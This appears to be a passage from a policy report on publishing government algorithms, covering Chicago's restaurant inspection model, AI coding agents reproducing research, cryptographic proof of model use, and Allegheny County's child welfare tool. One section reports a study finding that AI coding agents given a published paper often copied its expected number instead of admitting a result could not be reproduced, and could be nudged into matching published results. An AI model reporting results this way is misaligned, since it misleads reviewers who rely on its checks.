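- The agency's computers may automatically run whatever is in the public repository. Someone who took it over could then change the scores or reach the agency's records.
- Some file formats for trained models can run hidden commands when a person opens them. This mainly endangers people who download a file that an attacker has replaced.
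- A website may calculate a score as soon as somebody submits an application. In that case, the scoring code is part of an online service and needs the same protection.

An agency can deal with most of these risks without withholding the model. It can keep passwords and server addresses out of the code, and publish a separate copy that has no connection to the working system. It can release the coefficients as a plain table, which contains no executable code. Under the Government Digital Service's test, the agency could still withhold a particular file if it could explain how an attacker would use that file.

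NHS England's order did not make this distinction. Eden, who opposed the order from the start, describes most of NHS England's public repositories as data sets, internal tools, guidance, research tools and designs for web pages. The four organisations have withdrawn code for vaccination and screening services, where caution is easier to defend, but also the analytical code behind some health statistics. An attacker would usually gain little from a program that turns hospital records into a table of averages, as long as it contains no passwords or patient data. Withdrawing it deprives researchers of the best way to find out how the government calculated those averages.

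Research offers little help in deciding what to withhold. *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI*, which the British government commissioned from the University of Greenwich, screened 14,561 academic records and found only 43 that met its criteria. An agency can learn more about its own risk by scanning its code with AI before publishing it. If the scan finds a password or a route into a live system, staff need to fix the problem even if they decide not to publish the code.

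## Whether anyone looks, and whether agencies act

An agency gains little from publishing its model if nobody competent examines the code, or if staff ignore what outsiders find. Chicago's code has been online since 2014, long enough to check whether outsiders have examined it and whether the city has acted on their findings.

### Who examines a published model

The city wanted readers. Gene Leynes, one of its data scientists, invited people in a tweet to "make a fool of me!", as long as their work was rigorous and reproducible. Smart Chicago Collaborative, a local civic technology organisation, quotes the tweet in a post.

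By August 2024 the repository had 406 stars and 130 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a personal copy made in a few clicks, so neither shows that anyone ran the code. Published work is better evidence, but there is far less of it. The two outside teams' studies took five years or more to appear, and a workshop paper, *Open Problems in (Un)fairness of the Retail Food Safety Inspection Process*, builds on both.

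Comparable figures for other governments' models are hard to find, but most of those models probably get less attention than Chicago's. Its release was unusually well documented, and the press covered it widely.

Other releases suggest that people read code when they are already in a dispute about it. The organisations suing France's benefits agency filed their analysis of its new model 15 days after it went online. In New York, defence lawyers had an expert reading the DNA software before the public could see it. Programmers went through Britain's epidemic model within weeks because the country was in lockdown. Nobody had a comparable reason to study Chicago's model. An early inspection does a restaurant little harm, and people in the Northwest of the city could not have known that the model would delay inspections there.

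That left academics, who need time, money and a question that conference reviewers will find interesting. Kannan and colleagues did their work partly with a National Science Foundation grant to one of them. A team that spent months confirming that a city's program worked as described would have trouble publishing the result, although the public would benefit from knowing it.

### Whether AI makes checking cheaper

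Reviewers have to get someone else's old code to run before they can test anything. AI coding agents, which read files, run commands and correct errors by themselves, can now do much of this work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the original data and code from 54 papers and set them 221 tasks, most of which were to produce a particular published result.

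| Result | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks the agent could not complete | 0% | 17.8% |

The files often lacked necessary software packages or referred to folders that existed only on the original researcher's computer. Claude Code got past these problems every time without human help. In 2024, the best agent scored only 19% on the hardest part of a similar test. Both companies have released stronger models since Alizadeh and colleagues ran their test, so even the newer figures are probably out of date.

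These success rates apply to code that was already known to work. Apart from ten tasks with missing data or code, the researchers kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs. An abandoned government repository could be much harder to reproduce. Chicago's is fairly promising because it includes the data and is written in R, in which Claude Code completed 91.9% of tasks correctly.

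Reproducing a figure is also only the first step in a review. An agent that recalculated Chicago's seven-day gain would confirm only that the code produces that number. Kannan and colleagues found the problems by examining the assumptions behind the number, and Singh and colleagues found them by asking who benefited. An agent can help with such questions, but the study did not test whether agents notice faults that a program's authors missed.

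Reviewers who use an AI agent to check an agency's claim should also withhold the agency's report until the agent has calculated its own answer. On the ten tasks that were impossible to reproduce, Claude Code and Codex always recognised this when they had only the files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code recognised it 63.3% of the time and Codex 90%, because they tended to copy the expected number from the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues could also nudge agents into searching for an analysis that matched the published result.

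A second experiment, in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), shows why the code itself still matters. Two agents tried to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published study, starting with little information and then receiving more. They could reach the study's main conclusions from a description of its methods, but they needed the original code to match its exact figures. An outsider with only an agency's description could likewise confirm the general result. But if a few scores differed, the outsider couldn't tell which version was wrong, just as the defence lawyers who rebuilt New York's DNA program couldn't.

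Cheaper checking could let local reporters or tenants' groups examine models even if they could never have paid a statistician. It could also produce findings faster than agencies can review them, as AI security scans did for British government teams. An outsider's complaint about fairness usually takes longer to assess than a report of a leaked password.

### What became of Chicago's model

Kannan and colleagues first met the people behind the model at ChiHackNight, a civic technology meetup that city employees and volunteers attended. Talking there made it easier to arrange meetings with the health department. The researchers considered meeting in person crucial because staff could explain context that was not obvious from the files. Working in Chicago probably helped, since a reader in another country could have commented on GitHub but not attended the meetup.

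Besides removing the inspector groups, they recommended that the department investigate why inspectors differed and find a better measure of success than the hit rate. They also wanted inputs with more information about the food, such as whether a restaurant handled chicken or lettuce, whether it kept food on display, and how long ago pest control had visited.

By then the city had another reason to rebuild the model. On 1 July 2018 inspectors began enforcing parts of a newer federal food code, according to the Chicago Department of Public Health's *Food Code Rules Update*. The change eliminated the category of 14 critical violations that the model predicted. Training a new model only on inspections under the new code would have been difficult, because a year later some restaurants had not yet been inspected under it. Kannan and colleagues suggested matching each old violation to a new one,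 so that the department could train the model on the older records and test it on the latest year.

There is no public sign that the department did this. The repository's last update on GitHub was on 15 April 2019, several months before Kannan and colleagues presented their paper. The published model still used the inspector groups when Singh and colleagues later analysed it, and the City of Chicago's project page still listed "Inspector assigned" as a predictor in January 2026. The city never removed the input from the version it published, even after one outside team had called it unfair and another had measured its effect.

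It is unknown what the health department did with its own version. Kannan and colleagues wrote about the model as though it was in use in 2019. Since then, staff could have retrained it, dropped the inspector variables or stopped using it altogether without updating the website, which still describes the 2014 test. A restaurant owner who looks up the coefficients today cannot tell whether they affect the next inspection. The city could settle this by adding a dated note to the repository on whether the model is in use and what has changed.

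### Proving which version is running

Such a note would help, but readers would have to trust the city that it was accurate. Chicago's public model never exactly matched the one in use, which has a separate input for each inspector. New York's crime lab used a different version of its software from the one the state had approved.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, proposed a technical solution in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They pointed out that publishing source code does not prove that an agency used it to make a particular decision. Their solution begins with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before using a model, the agency combines the model file m with a long random number r and publishes

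c = H(m, r)

H is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Nobody can work out the model from c. But if the agency changed even one coefficient, the string would be completely different, and finding another file that gives the same string is practically impossible. If a court later wants to see the model, the agency hands over m and r, and the court recalculates c to check that the agency has not switched files.

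The agency also commits to each person's data, x, and the resulting score, s. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows that model m gives score s for data x without revealing any of the three. Because every proof refers to the same c, claimants can confirm that a benefits office applied one model to everyone, even if the model is secret. The same methods can show that an office chose its random checks fairly and did not keep drawing until it got the names it wanted.

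Chicago could do something simpler, because its model is public. Each night it could publish a hash of that night's inputs and scores, which would reveal nothing about the next day's inspections. After the inspection cycle, it could release the full lists. Anyone could then check that the lists matched the hashes and recalculate the scores from the published coefficients. At present the recalculated scores would not match, so the city would have to switch to the grouped model or use zero-knowledge proofs to keep individual inspectors' coefficients private.

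These methods prove that an agency followed a fixed rule, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. They don't prove that the rule is fair, that the data are accurate or that staff act on the scores. Staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania once saw incorrect risk scores because of a technical glitch. If the program had applied the right formula to the wrong inputs, the proofs would still have been valid.

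### Seeing a system without being able to change it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, make a more general objection in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that people can look at code without understanding what it does in practice, and that people who do understand it may lack the power over the agency to hold anyone responsible, though supporters of transparency often assume otherwise. If a harmful practice continues after everybody has seen it, disclosure may only make the public more cynical. They recommend studying how a program works together with the staff, rules and institutions around it, not just its code.

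The Chicago case supports much of this. The inspector coefficients were visible from the start, and the published model still contains them. The best repair that Singh and colleagues tested changed how the department schedules visits rather than the code itself.

Agencies can ignore private reviews as well. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of abandoned systems, describes an outside audit of a Chilean program that scored children's need for protection. The audit found that the program relied on measures of poverty rather than safety, but the ministry in charge rejected the results. Spain's interior ministry refused requests to audit its system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, so the Eticas Foundation worked with victims to audit it from outside.

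Supporters of publication can reply that outsiders rarely need to force a change themselves, because they can take their findings to people with the power to do so. Lawyers took the French benefits agency's coefficients to France's highest administrative court. In Amsterdam, the responsible official ended a pilot after the city's own tests found bias. Ananny and Crawford could accept both examples, because each involved someone with authority over the system. Their objection is strongest where nobody has a duty to respond, as in Chicago. A city council could create that duty by requiring the agency to answer serious findings in writing, with reasons, by a fixed date.

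### Private access in Allegheny County

The main alternative to publication is to give selected researchers private access to the model and the records. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has done this with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Since August 2016, staff who answer the county's child abuse hotline have used the tool to help decide which families to investigate. State law requires them to investigate allegations of abuse, so the tool mainly affects reports of neglect.

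The tool estimates the chance that the county will take a child into foster care within two years, and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. Staff see only the highest score in the household, or a label based on it. Under the rules described in the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a score of 18 or more leads to an investigation if any child in the report is under 16, unless a supervisor overrides that default.

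Allegheny County commissioned several reviews of its family screening tool. According to the county's project page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, two academics examined the ethics before launch and found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. A consulting firm then studied how staff had adopted it, and a Stanford team measured its effects in 2019 and 2023.

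The second Stanford evaluation compared about 31,000 children reported before the county introduced the tool with about 20,000 reported after it was fully in place. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the gap between Black and White children shrank by 32% in investigations and 92% in case openings, and disappeared in removals from home. The county's table marks only the reduction in case openings as statistically significant. Other policies changed at the same time, and the later period included the first year of the pandemic.

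The county noted a "striking alignment" between the Stanford results and two other studies. One used Allegheny's data with a different method and found significant reductions in all three racial gaps. The other was a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, where the racial gap in investigations fell by half. The Stanford results alone would be weak evidence that such tools can reduce racial gaps, but together the studies make it more likely.

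A team at Carnegie Mellon University asked what would have happened if staff had followed the tool. The county supplied anonymised records, which the university stored securely. After the team wrote its paper, county employees told the team that they used a different dataset, and that the numbers identifying children in the team's version contained errors. The county sent new files on 27 April 2022, and two days later the team published a corrected analysis, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table covers reports from 2016 to 2018 that staff could choose whether to investigate.

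| Measure | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Black children investigated, tool alone | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| White children investigated, tool alone | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| Black children investigated, staff using the tool | 61.8% | 50.2% |
| White children investigated, staff using the tool | 52.8% | 43.1% |
| Accurate decisions, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accurate decisions, staff using the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

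The main finding held up, with staff reducing the racial gap from the 17.9 percentage points the tool alone would have produced to 7.1. But the accuracy comparison reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about whether the tool or the staff made better decisions. Private access helped because the county's analysts knew about problems in the data that the researchers could not see. That access had also caused some of the trouble, since the researchers had to work with whatever files the county sent. They published their code, but nobody can rerun it without the same records.

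This result is compatible with the Stanford evaluation, which compared staff before the tool with staff who had it. The Carnegie Mellon team compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone. Staff could have become more even-handed with the tool's help and still been fairer than its scores. But the corrected data include investigation rates from before the launch, when the gap was 7.8 points. By that measure, the gap fell by about 9%, compared with 32% in the Stanford evaluation. The two figures cover different periods, and the Carnegie Mellon figure does not adjust for other differences between the children, so neither establishes how much the tool helped.

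The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group obtained much more than Chicago published. The county gave them the weights for several versions of the model, about 800 facts for each child in reports from 2010 to 2014, and three months of records from the tool in use. With these they could test how the designers' choices affected families. With one score per household, the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of others. The analysis, by Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, found that other designs could have reduced such gaps without meaningful loss of accuracy. It used reports from before the tool existed, so it shows what the design would have done rather than what happened to actual families.

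The ACLU's researchers sent Allegheny County their paper in January 2023 and asked again for comments in February, but received none before they published it. The county has responded at length to others. It issued a written response to the ethics review it had commissioned, and its website has rebuttals to an Associated Press investigation and to the writer Virginia Eubanks, whom it had invited into the agency. The county's web page says that staff continue to refine the model in light of the evaluations the county commissioned, but doesn't mention the ACLU's findings.

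Families have the least access. Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents, told the Associated Press that many do not know the tool exists (*An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, WHYY). According to WESA (2023), Frank complained to the US Justice Department in October 2022 on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability. The county said at the time that it had not heard from the department. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research that found even hotline staff received little information about how the tool worked and made a game of working it out together.

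The county held public meetings about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a critical study of the county's documents, notes that presenters assured people that the tool would use only data the county already had. It also lists the outsiders named in the official process evaluation: service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but no parents who had been through an investigation.

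Allegheny County's child welfare tool has had more outside scrutiny than Chicago's restaurant inspection tool. This is partly because researchers had private access to records of decisions about real children, which no city could post on GitHub. But taking children from their parents would attract more attention than restaurant inspections however the data was shared. The county also decided who received the data, and the ACLU's work took two years from request to publication.

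The county could keep this arrangement and still publish the weights, which it has already given to an organisation that criticises it. The weights contain no family's records. A parent's lawyer could use them to see whether an old jail record or a mental health diagnosis raises a score, although calculating a client's score would also require the county's data on that family.
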